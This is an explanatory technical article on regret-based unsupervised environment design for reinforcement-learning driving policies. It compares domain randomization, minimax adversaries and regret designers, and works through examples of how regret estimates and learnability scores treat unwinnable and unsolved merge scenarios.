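# Regret-based unsupervised environment design for driving tasks and scenarios

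## Training a driving policy on scenarios chosen by an algorithm

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of machine-learning methods in which an algorithm chooses the simulated environments a program trains on and changes its choices as the program improves. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* and tested a solution on simulated mazes and a hopping robot. Other researchers have since applied the idea to driving, where the environments are race tracks, intersections, merging lanes and snippets of recorded traffic. "Unsupervised" means that a developer lists what may vary in the simulation, and the algorithm decides which variations the car encounters and when.

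### How a car learns to drive in simulation

The driving policy is a function, nearly always a neural network, that maps what the car perceives to what the car does. Reinforcement learning improves this policy by trial and error. At every time step, the policy receives an observation, which may be a camera image, a bird's-eye map or a list of nearby vehicles with their speeds. It outputs an action, typically an amount of steering and of acceleration or braking. The simulator then advances the scene by a fraction of a second and returns a reward, a number that scores the step.

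Rewards differ considerably between projects. For an intersection task, *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving* (Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues, 2024) rewards progress along the route and adds a bonus that grows with speed up to a target speed. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026), the reward depends only on rare events, namely whether a car reaches its goal, hits something or leaves the road.

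An episode is one run from start to finish. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a collision ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as a collision now. The value function gives the policy's expected return from a given situation onward. A second neural network usually learns to predict this value.

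Most driving work trains the policy with a standard algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers about 100 papers that use the open-source simulator CARLA. PPO lets the policy drive for a while and then calculates an advantage for each action, which is how much better the outcome was than the value network predicted. It makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. PPO also clips the update, so once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its old value, usually 10% or 20%, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective. This limits how much a single lucky drive can change the policy.

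The policy learns by comparing the outcomes of different actions. If every possible action in a scene leads to the same crash, the value network soon predicts the crash, the advantages shrink to about zero, and the policy has nothing to learn from the scene.

The trials take place in simulators because reinforcement learning needs far more driving than anyone could safely collect on real roads, as *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) explains. CARLA renders photorealistic streets but is slow for this purpose. Newer simulators such as Gigaflow and Waymax drop raw sensor data, represent the world as vehicles and lanes, and run much faster.

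### What the simulator leaves open

A simulator supplies the physics and the rules of the road, but the details of each scene still have to be chosen. On a race track, these are the shape of the circuit and perhaps the grip of the surface. Traffic scenes have many more. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) leave open the road layout, the car's start and destination, the number and types of other road users, and each one's destination, desired speed and distance from the middle of its lane. Brunnbauer and colleagues point out that even a seemingly simple scene, with five vehicles meeting at a four-way intersection and three pedestrians on the pavement, has a vast number of variants.

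A level is one way of filling in all these blanks, such as a single race track or traffic situation. The word comes from video games, and people who work on driving tend to say "scenario" instead. Levels can also come from recordings rather than a generator. Koprulu and colleagues take theirs from about 100,000 recorded traffic scenes, so the only blank to fill in is the scene number.

The formal name for such a half-finished simulator is an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or underspecified POMDP. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the driver sees just some of that state, since a parked van can hide a cyclist. "Underspecified" means that some parameters are still blank. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, write it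 as

M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

where A is the set of actions, O the set of observations and S the set of states. The function I turns a state into an observation, R turns it into a reward, and γ is the discount factor. An ordinary POMDP has all of these. The addition is Θ, the set of possible settings of the free parameters, and it enters through the transition function T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S), which gives the probabilities of the next state. A car that enters a bend on ice ends up somewhere else than a car that enters it on dry asphalt with the same steering, and the difference lies in θ.

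Fixing one θ from Θ gives one level. The expected return of policy π on that level is

V^θ(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

with the expectation taken over whatever is random in the traffic and in the policy's own choices. The standard definition keeps θ out of the observation, as Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, notes. Nobody tells the policy that this is the icy level; it has to work that out from how the car behaves. When several cars learn at once, Brunnbauer and colleagues and Koprulu and colleagues replace the decision process with a stochastic game, in which each car has its own observations and rewards. The free parameters play the same part as before.

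### Random levels, hard levels and levels that fit the policy

Once Θ is defined, Dennis and colleagues choose how to sample from it with a rule Λ, which takes the current policy and returns a probability distribution over settings of the free parameters. Much driving research can be described this way. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) argues that replaying natural traffic, working through a curriculum and training against an adversary differ mainly in the distribution of scenarios, and hardly at all in the basic form of the learning.

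The simplest rule for choosing levels, domain randomization (DR), ignores the policy and draws each level from a fixed distribution, often a uniform one, throughout training. A minimax adversary is a designer rewarded for making the policy's return as low as possible, so the levels it chooses depend closely on the policy. A designer can also aim for levels that the policy currently fails but could learn to handle.

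In one example, a car on an on-ramp has to join the main road before the ramp ends at a barrier. The free parameters are the remaining ramp length, the car's starting speed, the road's grip, and the number, spacing and behaviour of the cars on the main road.

Domain randomization will mostly produce easy merges. Suppose a merge is demanding only when the ramp is short, the traffic fast, the gaps tight and the road slippery, and that each of these means landing in the worst tenth of its range. Independent draws then produce one such scene in ten thousand. Adding more free parameters makes the useful combinations even rarer, which is Jiang's general objection to sampling at random from a large space.

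An average scene of ordinary traffic adds little to a driving policy's training. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) examined a random subset of recordings from Waymo's self-driving fleet. In about half of the scenes, Waymo's car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, other road users were moving, but not necessarily close enough to affect the car. A planner trained on a random tenth of the data did as well as one trained on all of it. When the researchers kept the amount of data at a tenth but favoured difficult scenes, collisions fell by 15% compared with training on the full set. These planners learned by imitating recorded driving, so the figures do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Koprulu and colleagues make a similar criticism of uniform sampling, the standard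 scheme in reinforcement learning. They argue that it uses interactions on scenarios that are too easy to teach the policy anything, and on others that are still too hard for it to make progress on.

Random levels can nonetheless train a good policy if there are enough of them. Gigaflow's policy trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days, and in a long test it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *TerraZero* (2026) describes Gigaflow's method as domain randomization combined with self-play, in which the policy also drives the other cars. Self-play makes driving harder as training goes on, because the other cars improve with the policy, so Gigaflow's results cannot be credited to random levels alone. Still, they suggest that the main drawback of domain randomization in driving is wasted computation.

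The minimax adversary has a different problem, which is that it can choose scenarios no driver could survive. Suppose the car on the ramp is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a lorry on its left and a wall on its right, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 39 metres to stop. If the barrier is 45 metres away, an alert driver who brakes within a fifth of a second stops in time. If the barrier is 30 metres away, even a driver who brakes fully from the first instant hits it at about 43 km/h.

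A policy that has not yet learned to brake in time crashes on both the 45-metre and the 30-metre ramp. If the penalty for a crash is fixed, its return is about the same on both, so an adversary rewarded for low return gets no extra reward for choosing the 45-metre ramp, even though the policy can learn only from that one. Once the policy has learned to stop on the 45-metre ramp, its return there rises, and the adversary gets more reward by always choosing the 30-metre ramp.

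The 30-metre ramp is an unwinnable scenario. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, give a formal test. A scenario θ is solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely, that is, if

max over all policies π of V^θ(π) ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum return that counts as safe. They argue that an unconstrained adversary tends to generate scenarios that fail this test, such as a sudden rear-end collision from a blind spot, and that the large penalty then arrives whatever the policy does. The useful learning signal disappears, and the policy drifts into overcautious driving. Making the other cars behave plausibly does not cure this, in their view, because a manoeuvre can be perfectly reasonable for the car that makes it and still leave the learning car no way out.

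The test is easier to state than to run. One safe drive proves that a scenario is solvable, but even crashes by a hundred different drivers don't prove that it is unsolvable. A short calculation answers the question for the ramp. In a scene where a dozen cars react to one another, researchers usually have to settle for checking whether a reference driver gets through safely.

### The question about regret

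Rewarding the designer for regret may avoid this problem. Regret is the best return any policy could get on a level minus the return the current policy gets there. On the 45-metre ramp, regret is large for as long as the policy keeps crashing. On the 30-metre ramp, it is about zero because the best driver crashes too, so the designer earns almost no reward for building that ramp. This requires knowing the best possible return, which nobody knows for most driving scenes, so working systems use an estimate instead. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a second driver for comparison, while prioritized level replay scores the levels a policy has already driven and brings back the highest-scoring ones more often. It is not yet settled whether designers that use such estimates avoid unwinnable driving scenarios better than adversaries that only minimise the policy's return.

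The evidence comes partly from the levels each designer produces and partly from how well the resulting policies drive. Researchers mostly measure driving by zero-shot transfer, which means testing a policy on levels it never trained on. Jiang's definition allows no gradient updates on the test level. For instance, Jiang and colleagues train policies on generated tracks and test them on copies of Formula One circuits. The test is fair only if the new levels share the training levels' observations and basic dynamics, though they may be longer, busier or more intricate than anything in training.

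Transfer tests can expose weaknesses that fresh samples from the training distribution would miss. When Dennis and colleagues trained policies on randomly scattered blocks, the policies handled a changed number of blocks well but failed every trial in two human-designed mazes. Transfer is only indirect evidence about unwinnable scenarios, though, because an algorithm could waste a third of its levels on ramps that nobody survives and still train a decent driver if the other two thirds were good.

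## What the scenario designer is rewarded for: low return or high regret

Whether a designer builds ramps that nobody can survive depends first on what it is rewarded for. Dennis and colleagues compare three kinds of designer and match each with a rule for decisions under ignorance, where nobody can assign probabilities to the circumstances. Decision theorists argued over these rules around 1950, and many of their arguments apply to driving.

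### Three rules for deciding without probabilities

In a decision under ignorance, the payoff depends on both the chosen option and a "state of nature" that nobody knows beforehand. In driving, the options are the possible policies, the states of nature are the levels, and the payoff is the expected return V^θ(π). A developer may know that icy ramps and tight gaps exist without knowing how often the car will meet both at once.

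Manski (2019) writes in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that nearly everyone accepts the advice to reject an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. That usually leaves many options. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) used axioms to study the rules for choosing among them, and Dennis and colleagues borrow his terminology.

The oldest rule, which goes back to Laplace, treats all states as equally probable:

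choose π to maximise the average of V^θ(π) over all θ in Θ

Abraham Wald's maximin rule looks only at each policy's worst level:

choose π to maximise (min over θ of V^θ(π))

Wald wrote in terms of losses, so his version minimises the maximum loss, hence "minimax". He thought it reasonable when no credible probabilities exist. Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and proposed using regret instead, which in the same notation is

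Regret(π, θ) = (max over π′ of V^θ(π′)) − V^θ(π)

The minimax-regret rule is then

choose π to minimise (max over θ of Regret(π, θ))

Each rule has a corresponding designer.

| Designer | Levels it gives policy π | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Uniform draws from Θ | Laplace |
| Minimax adversary | The θ with the lowest V^θ(π) | Wald's maximin |
| Regret designer | The θ with the highest Regret(π, θ) | Savage's minimax regret |

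Dennis and colleagues formalize the connection between level design and decision rules by giving every policy its own distribution of levels and ranking policies by their average return on those levels. The top policy is the best one under Laplace's rule if levels are drawn uniformly, and under Wald's rule if each policy is given its worst level. Minimax regret needs a more complicated distribution, because a policy's return on its highest-regret level does not measure its regret. They therefore mix that level with a baseline distribution, in proportions that make the average return fall as worst-case regret rises. In practice, designers skip the mixture and look for levels with high regret.

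All three rules have known weaknesses. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates that the result of Laplace's rule depends on how the states are divided. Suppose one option pays 8 in one state and 2 in another, while a rival pays 1 and 7. With equal weights, the first option wins by 5 to 4. If the second state is split into two identical copies, each state gets a weight of one third and the rival wins by 5 to 4. The same problem arises with simulator parameters. Uniformly sampling the length of a ramp produces a different mix of merges from uniformly sampling the time until the ramp ends, and neither choice is obviously neutral.

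Adding copies of a state changes neither the worst return nor the highest regret, so the other two rules avoid this problem. Gustafsson argues that they have other faults instead, and proves that no rule can satisfy five attractive conditions together, one of which is indifference to copies. Minimax regret violates the condition that adding an option should not change the ranking of the others. Herman Chernoff considered this a serious defect in 1954. Manski disagrees, arguing that a unique minimax-regret choice never violates the basic advice.

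For a driving simulator, Chernoff's point means that regret depends on which drivers count as possible. The car on the ramp in the previous section needs 39 metres to stop if it brakes at once and 44 metres if the driver takes a fifth of a second to react. Suppose the policy crashes on a 40-metre ramp and every crash carries the same penalty. Its regret is large if the comparison includes a driver with instant reactions, and zero if every driver in it needs that fifth of a second.

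### Four merges

Suppose a simulator contains only four merges. A successful merge earns between 80 and 95 points, and a crash loses between 40 and 100, depending on its severity.

In the open gap, traffic is light and the policy already merges well. In the tight gap, a car that accelerates early can get in, but the policy accelerates too late and hits another car. The pinned car has traffic on every side until the ramp ends, and braking would only replace a crash into the barrier with an equally hard crash from behind. In the last merge, a stalled lorry blocks the ramp, too close for any driver to stop or steer around it. Full braking would soften the impact, but the policy has not learned to brake.

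| Merge | Current return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open gap | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| Tight gap | −60 | 80 | 140 |
| Pinned car | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Stalled lorry | −100 | −40 | 60 |

Domain randomization spends a quarter of the training on each merge. The minimax adversary picks either the pinned car or the stalled lorry, which tie for the lowest return at −100. If it picks the lorry, the policy can learn to brake, which raises its return on that merge towards −40. The pinned car then has the lowest return, so the adversary keeps picking it, even though the policy has nothing to learn there.

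Wald's rule has the same problem. Every policy has a worst case of −100 because of the pinned car, so a driver who handles the other merges perfectly ranks no higher than one who crashes in all four.

The regret designer picks the tight gap, where the policy has 140 points to gain. Suppose the policy learns that merge and earns 75 there. Its regret on the tight gap falls to 5, and the highest regret is then the 60 points on the stalled lorry, where merging is impossible.

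*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument that rewarding regret steers the designer away from impossible levels, because the optimal policy does poorly on them too. This holds for the pinned car, where all policies do equally poorly, but not for the stalled lorry, where the optimal policy does poorly and the current one does worse. Regret is zero only when the policy has nothing left to gain on a level, and a policy can still have a lot to gain on a level it cannot win.

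Training on the stalled lorry may still be useful, since a car that brakes before an unavoidable crash does less damage. But a regret designer does not filter out all unwinnable scenarios. The solvability test of Mei and colleagues would exclude this merge for any safety threshold above −40.

### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues prove that, if success and failure are far enough apart, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. Their Theorem 1 sorts all achievable returns into two bands. Successes lie between S_min and S_max and failures between F_min and F_max, with F_max below S_min. The theorem has three conditions:

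- S_max − S_min < S_min − F_max, so the success band is narrower than the gap between the bands.
- F_max − F_min < S_min − F_max, so the failure band is narrower than that gap too.
- A single policy exists that succeeds on every level where any policy can.

In the four merges, returns for successes range from 80 to 95, a width of 15, and returns for failures range from −100 to −40, a width of 60. The two ranges are 80 − (−40) = 120 apart, so both inequalities hold. The table doesn't show whether the last condition holds, because the best returns on the open and tight gaps might come from different drivers. It is plausible here, since a driver who can see the traffic can merge gently into the open gap and accelerate hard into the tight one.

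The proof compares the minimax-regret policy with a policy π* that succeeds wherever success is possible. On a winnable merge, π* and the best driver both get returns in the success band, so the regret of π* is at most 15. On an unwinnable merge, both returns are in the failure band, so its regret is at most 60. The worst-case regret of π* is therefore at most 60. A policy that fails a winnable merge earns at most −40 where the best driver earns at least 80, so its regret is at least 120. The minimax-regret policy has the lowest worst-case regret, so it cannot fail a winnable merge.

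The other two rules lack this property, and Dennis and colleagues construct a counterexample for each. In the maximin counterexample, one policy earns 0 on both of two levels, and a second policy earns 100 on one level and −1 on the other. Only the 100 is a success. Maximin picks the first policy, which never succeeds, because its worst return is 0 and the second policy's is −1. Minimax regret picks the second policy, because its worst-case regret is 1 and the first policy's is 100.

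The counterexample for uniform sampling has five levels, and a return of 75 or more counts as success. One policy earns 75 on every level. Each of five rival policies fails a different level, earning 0 there and 100 on the other four. Laplace's rule ranks every rival above the first policy because each rival averages 80, even though each fails a level that the first policy passes. Changing the level probabilities does not help, because at least one rival averages 80 or more under any fixed distribution.

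### From the solution back to training

Theorem 1 applies to the policy at the end of a successful optimisation. One way to reach that policy is through a zero-sum game in which the designer tries to maximise regret and the policy tries to minimise it. Beukman and colleagues explain that the policy is a minimax-regret policy at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several learners together may never converge to such an equilibrium. The theorem also relies on true regret, which designers have to estimate in practice.

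The theorem does not cover the levels that the policy meets during training, but its inequalities still have a consequence for them. In the four merges, a policy that always fails a winnable merge has a regret of at least 120 there, while regret on an unwinnable merge cannot exceed 60. A designer that always chose the merge with the highest true regret would therefore not choose an unwinnable one until the policy had learned the winnable ones. After that, regret on the winnable merges is at most 15, and the stalled lorry can have the highest regret.

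Even this ordering is less reliable when outcomes vary by chance. Suppose the policy gets into the tight gap in 60% of its attempts, earning 80, and crashes in the rest, earning −60. Its expected return is 24, which falls in neither band, and its regret is 56. The designer now earns more for the stalled lorry, whose regret is 60, although the policy still crashes in 40% of its attempts at a merge it could learn.

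### How driving rewards blur success and failure

Theorem 1 suits tasks with a clear outcome, such as reaching the exit of a maze. Driving rewards often also depend on how the car reaches its destination. This is reward shaping, which gives extra reward for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and confidently identified shaping in 13.

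*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses a reward of this kind in CARLA. The policy gains 200 points for reaching the goal and loses 500 for a collision, and it also gains or loses points at every step for its progress, lane position, heading and speed. Reaching the goal is therefore worth 700 points more than a collision in an otherwise identical drive. If the other terms can move the total by up to R points in either kind of drive, both bands are R wide and the gap between them shrinks to 700 − R, so the theorem's conditions require R to be below 350. The policy loses 20 points for each step in the wrong lane, so 18 such steps would exceed that limit.

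Rewards for progress can give a crash almost the same return as a success. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards the policy for the percentage of the route it completes, with deductions for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and subtracts one extra point. With large training batches, this reward produced better driving in CARLA than a popular shaped reward did.

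The same reward could be misleading for a regret designer. If we ignore discounting, a policy that crashes after 95% of a winnable route earns 94 points out of 100, so its regret is 6. A second route has an impassable blockage at 60%. The best driver stops there with 60 points, while the policy crashes at 10% and earns 9, so its regret is 51. The designer therefore chooses the second route, even though nobody can finish it.

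When penalties grow with impact speed, crashes at different speeds get different scores. One example, listed by Knox and colleagues, is the reward for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It deducts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for hitting a pedestrian or fixed obstacle at v metres per second. On the ramp from the previous section, a policy that never brakes hits the barrier at 25 metres per second and loses 625,500 points. If the ramp is 40 metres long, the best driver stops just in time, so the policy's regret is about 625,500. If it is 38 metres long, even the best driver hits the barrier, at about 15 km/h, and loses 17,500 points, so the policy's regret is 608,000. The two regret values differ by less than 3%, although the crash is avoidable only on the longer ramp.

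With failures spread this widely, the theorem's conclusion can also fail. For example, a driver may have to choose between merging into a gap and braking before it can tell whether the gap will stay open. Merging scores 80 if the gap stays open and −300 if it closes. Braking scores −50 either way, because the car scrapes along the barrier. If the gap closes, no driver can avoid a crash, so the policy of merging succeeds wherever success is possible. But its worst-case regret is 250, compared with 130 for braking, so of these two policies minimax regret selects braking, even though that policy never merges.

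Whether even a simple reward meets the conditions can depend on what counts as failure. In one intersection task that Knox and colleagues describe, a car gains 1 for crossing, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 for each fifth of a second, with a limit of 20 seconds. A car that waits safely at the junction until time runs out ends with −1. If that counts as success, the success band is 2 points wide, the failure band 1 point and the gap 9, so the inequalities hold. If it counts as failure, the failure band is 10 points wide and the gap only 1, so they do not hold.

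With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision at the end of those 20 seconds lowers the return by about 3.7 instead of 10. The failure band is then wider than the gap even if waiting counts as success. Discounting also means that an unavoidable crash can produce regret merely because a better driver could have delayed it.

A more basic problem is that the drive with the highest return may not be the best one. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven scored the car that crashes higher. If the road ahead is impassable and staying parked is the only safe choice, a designer using such a reward would assign regret to a driver who makes that choice.

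Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping. A regret designer could follow this advice by scoring only the outcome, with 1 for a safe merge and 0 for anything else, while the policy continued to train on the shaped reward. Any merge that no policy can complete safely would then have zero regret, including the one with the stalled lorry. The designer would get no reward for choosing that merge, even though it teaches the policy to brake before a crash it cannot avoid.

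## Estimating regret when the best possible drive is unknown

Even when the reward depends only on the outcome, a regret-based designer needs to know the best possible return on each level. Ideally, according to Dennis and colleagues, it would hold the level fixed and train a second driver on it until that driver is optimal. That takes a full training run for every level, and a designer goes through thousands of levels, so methods use approximations instead, as *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) notes.

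### Comparing two drivers

In PAIRED, the comparison driver is the antagonist and the policy being trained is the protagonist. Both drive the same level several times, and the estimate is

regret ≈ (best return among the antagonist's drives) − (average return of the protagonist's drives)

Dennis and colleagues use the antagonist's best drive because they found this reduced noise and gave the designer a more accurate reward for building hard but solvable levels. The estimate is usually too low when the antagonist drives worse than the best possible driver. It is negative if the antagonist's best drive is worse than the protagonist's average. In the settings that worked best on mazes, negative estimates counted as zero.

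Dennis and colleagues also tried doing without a fixed antagonist. In one version, every driver in a population tried the level once, and the regret estimate was the best return minus the population's average. In another, the antagonist was whichever of two drivers was currently performing better. Both versions produced policies that could solve mazes that policies trained with domain randomization or minimax could not, but neither did as well as the original version with a fixed antagonist. They suspect that the designer and a fixed antagonist learn to coordinate, which is impossible when the antagonist keeps changing.

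### Scores from the policy's own drives

Prioritized level replay needs no second driver. Most of its scores compare what happened on a drive with what the value network predicted. The basic quantity is the temporal-difference error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which is positive when a single step turned out better than predicted. The advantage that PPO calculates for each action is a weighted sum of these errors:

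Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much later errors count. At λ = 1, the advantage is simply the return from step t onward minus the predicted return. For a drive of T steps, three common scores are:

- absolute value loss = average over all steps of |Aₜ|
- positive value loss = average over all steps of max(Aₜ, 0)
- maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) = average over all steps of R_max − V(sₜ), where R_max is the highest return the policy has ever had on the level

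*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which introduced the replay method, scored levels by absolute value loss, on the reasoning that an agent can learn more from a level when the value network's prediction is further off in either direction. Jiang and colleagues object that this score does not generally correspond to regret. They write that it may help train the value network quickly, but over a long run it can favour policies whose results vary a lot.

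Positive value loss counts only the cases where a drive goes better than predicted. These show that the policy can do better on that level than it usually does, and the difference gives a rough estimate of the regret. Jiang and colleagues call this estimate highly biased because it compares the policy with its own current performance, which may be poor. MaxMC removes some of the bias by using the best return so far, R_max. When rewards arrive throughout the drive, Jiang and colleagues compare R_max only with V(s₀), the prediction at the start, because halfway round a track the value network predicts only the points still to come, while R_max covers the whole lap.

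For replay, Jiang and colleagues used positive value loss on race tracks and MaxMC in mazes. Both were still the typical choices in 2026, according to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

Learnability is not an estimate of regret at all. If the policy succeeds on a level with probability p, the score is

learnability = p(1 − p)

The score p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a scenario, peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) interpret the score as an expected improvement, with p as the chance of a successful drive to learn from and 1 − p as the policy's room to improve.

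### An unwinnable merge and an unsolved one

Suppose a car is boxed in on a ramp and will crash whatever it does. The crash usually scores −100, but it scores −70 if the car behind happens to brake a little, which the driver can't influence. Four drives return −100, −100, −70 and −100, and the value network has learned their average, −92.5.

This example simplifies the arithmetic by treating each drive as a single step, so the advantage is the return minus −92.5. The four advantages are −7.5, −7.5, 22.5 and −7.5. Absolute value loss averages 45/4 = 11.25, and positive value loss averages 22.5/4 = 5.625. MaxMC is −70 − (−92.5) = 22.5. PAIRED's estimate is also 22.5 if its antagonist gets the same four returns. Learnability is 0 because the policy never succeeds. True regret is also 0, because no driver can expect a return better than −92.5.

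Suppose the best driver scores 80 on a tight but winnable merge, while the policy has crashed every time and scored −100. The value network has learned to predict −100. True regret is 180, but every score is zero because returns never differ from the prediction, R_max equals it, and p is 0. PAIRED's estimate is also zero unless the antagonist has found a way to complete the merge.

The table adds a winnable merge where the policy scores 80 in half its drives and −100 in the rest. For PAIRED, the assumption is that the antagonist gets the same returns as the protagonist.

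| Score | Unwinnable, one mild crash | Winnable, never solved | Winnable, solved half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| PAIRED's estimate | 22.5 | 0 | 90 |
| Absolute value loss | 11.25 | 0 | 90 |
| Positive value loss | 5.625 | 0 | 45 |
| MaxMC | 22.5 | 0 | 90 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

All five scores are highest for the half-solved merge. But the four regret estimates can also be high because of luck alone, and none of the five distinguishes a merge that nobody can complete from one that the policy has not solved yet. A designer that relies on these scores will therefore avoid many impossible levels, but also the hardest solvable ones.

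How long a lucky drive affects the regret estimate depends on the score used. Prioritized level replay scores a level after each drive, so positive value loss is 22.5 after the mild crash and drops to zero after the next ordinary crash. MaxMC stays at 22.5 however often the policy drives the level, because R_max never goes down.

These errors are small next to the scores of the half-solved merge, but they matter for merges that the policy has barely begun to solve. With an accurate value network, a merge that returns 80 with probability p and −100 otherwise has a positive value loss of 180 × p(1 − p). If the policy succeeds once in fifty attempts, this is about 3.5, which is below the unwinnable merge's 5.625, although true regret is about 176. After the first success, MaxMC equals true regret exactly.

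The same formula shows that positive value loss is proportional to learnability when the value network is accurate and only two returns are possible, so in theory the choice between the two measures makes little difference.

### What the scores favoured in robot navigation

How regret is estimated matters a great deal in practice. Rutherford and colleagues tested scores meant to estimate it in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses laser range readings to reach a goal on a cluttered 11-by-11-metre map. Like a car, the robot has to steer continuously and sees only part of its surroundings.

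One experiment ran the best policy trained with prioritized level replay and MaxMC on random maps and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. It then ran the policy on these maps again and compared their MaxMC and positive value loss scores with how often the policy succeeded. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that maps the robot had already mastered often scored as high as those it was still learning.

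Rutherford and colleagues suspect that scores based on the value network's predictions are noisy, because a robot that sees little of the map cannot predict its return well. The merges from the previous section show how poor predictions can favour easy levels. The policy earned 90 in the open gap, where its regret was 5, and −100 as the pinned car, where its regret was 0. If the two merges look identical from the top of the ramp and are equally common, the value network predicts −5 for both. In the one-step calculation, positive value loss is then 95 for the open gap and 0 for the pinned car, while MaxMC is 95 and −95. With either score, the designer avoids the unwinnable merge but picks one that the policy has already mastered.

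The levels that each method stored during training fit this explanation. With prioritized level replay, the policy succeeded in about 85% of its attempts on the stored levels, and average learnability was 0.01 to 0.02 out of a possible 0.25. With ACCEL, a variant that also makes small random changes to stored levels, the success rate was 94% to 97% and average learnability was 0.01. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that much of the training was spent on levels from which the policy had nothing left to learn.

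These averages also give a rough idea of how many hopeless levels were stored. When average learnability is close to zero, the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on almost every level, so a success rate of 85% means that it nearly always failed on about 15% of the stored levels. For random levels, the share was about 30%. The two figures come from different policies, and some of the failures were surely on winnable levels, but the estimates do seem to have filtered out some of the hopeless ones.

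### Training on levels the policy sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues propose sampling for learnability (SFL), which measures success rates directly. In JaxNav, SFL draws 5,000 random maps, runs the policy on them without training it, and keeps the 100 maps with the highest learnability. The policy trains on those for 50 updates, and then the search starts again. The maps SFL kept had an average learnability of 0.22 and a success rate of 59%, and they were solvable considerably more often than the maps kept by prioritized level replay.

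To test robustness, the researchers drew 10,000 random solvable maps and ran each trained policy ten times on every one. They then reran each policy on the maps where it did worst, so that a few unlucky runs would not distort the result. All methods had similar success rates over the full set, but SFL did better on the worst maps over a wide range of cut-offs. It also did better when four robots shared a map, where the regret-based methods did not beat domain randomization. SFL's extra driving added little training time, because it involved no learning and ran on thousands of maps in parallel. A single-robot training run took 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with ordinary prioritized level replay.

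Two further experiments suggest that the score is the main cause of the difference. Prioritized level replay and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC. A cruder version of SFL gave the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1. It still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav, although it did worse than SFL with p(1 − p).

The experiment most relevant to unwinnable scenarios used the failure rate, 1 − p, as the score. If the best policy always succeeds on a map, then 1 − p is the true regret, measured in success rate. When Rutherford and colleagues offered only solvable maps, this score did about as well as learnability. When they also allowed unsolvable maps, it did poorly, because those maps have a failure rate of 100% and ranked highest. Without filtering out unsolvable maps, choosing the highest 1 − p is exactly what a minimax adversary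 does when only success counts. In these experiments, regret was a good objective, but its advantage over minimax depended on knowing which maps were solvable.

Learnability avoids that problem only where outcomes are reliable, and Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. Suppose a gap in traffic closes half the time without warning, but going for it is still the best choice. A policy that always goes for it succeeds half the time (p = 0.5), so it gets the maximum learnability score of 0.25 even though it has nothing left to learn.

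### Scoring missed opportunities

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that positive value loss is the wrong measure. The policy tends to do worse than expected on hard levels, and positive value loss ignores the drives where this happens. Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), identifies moments when the policy was in a good position and then wasted it.

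The argument starts with a lower bound on the best possible return. In a deterministic simulator, a driver can repeat the actions that led to any point in an earlier drive and then carry on with the current policy. The best return must therefore be at least

max over t of (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ))

provided that V is the policy's true value function. Subtracting V(s₀), the policy's expected return from the start, gives a lower bound on regret.

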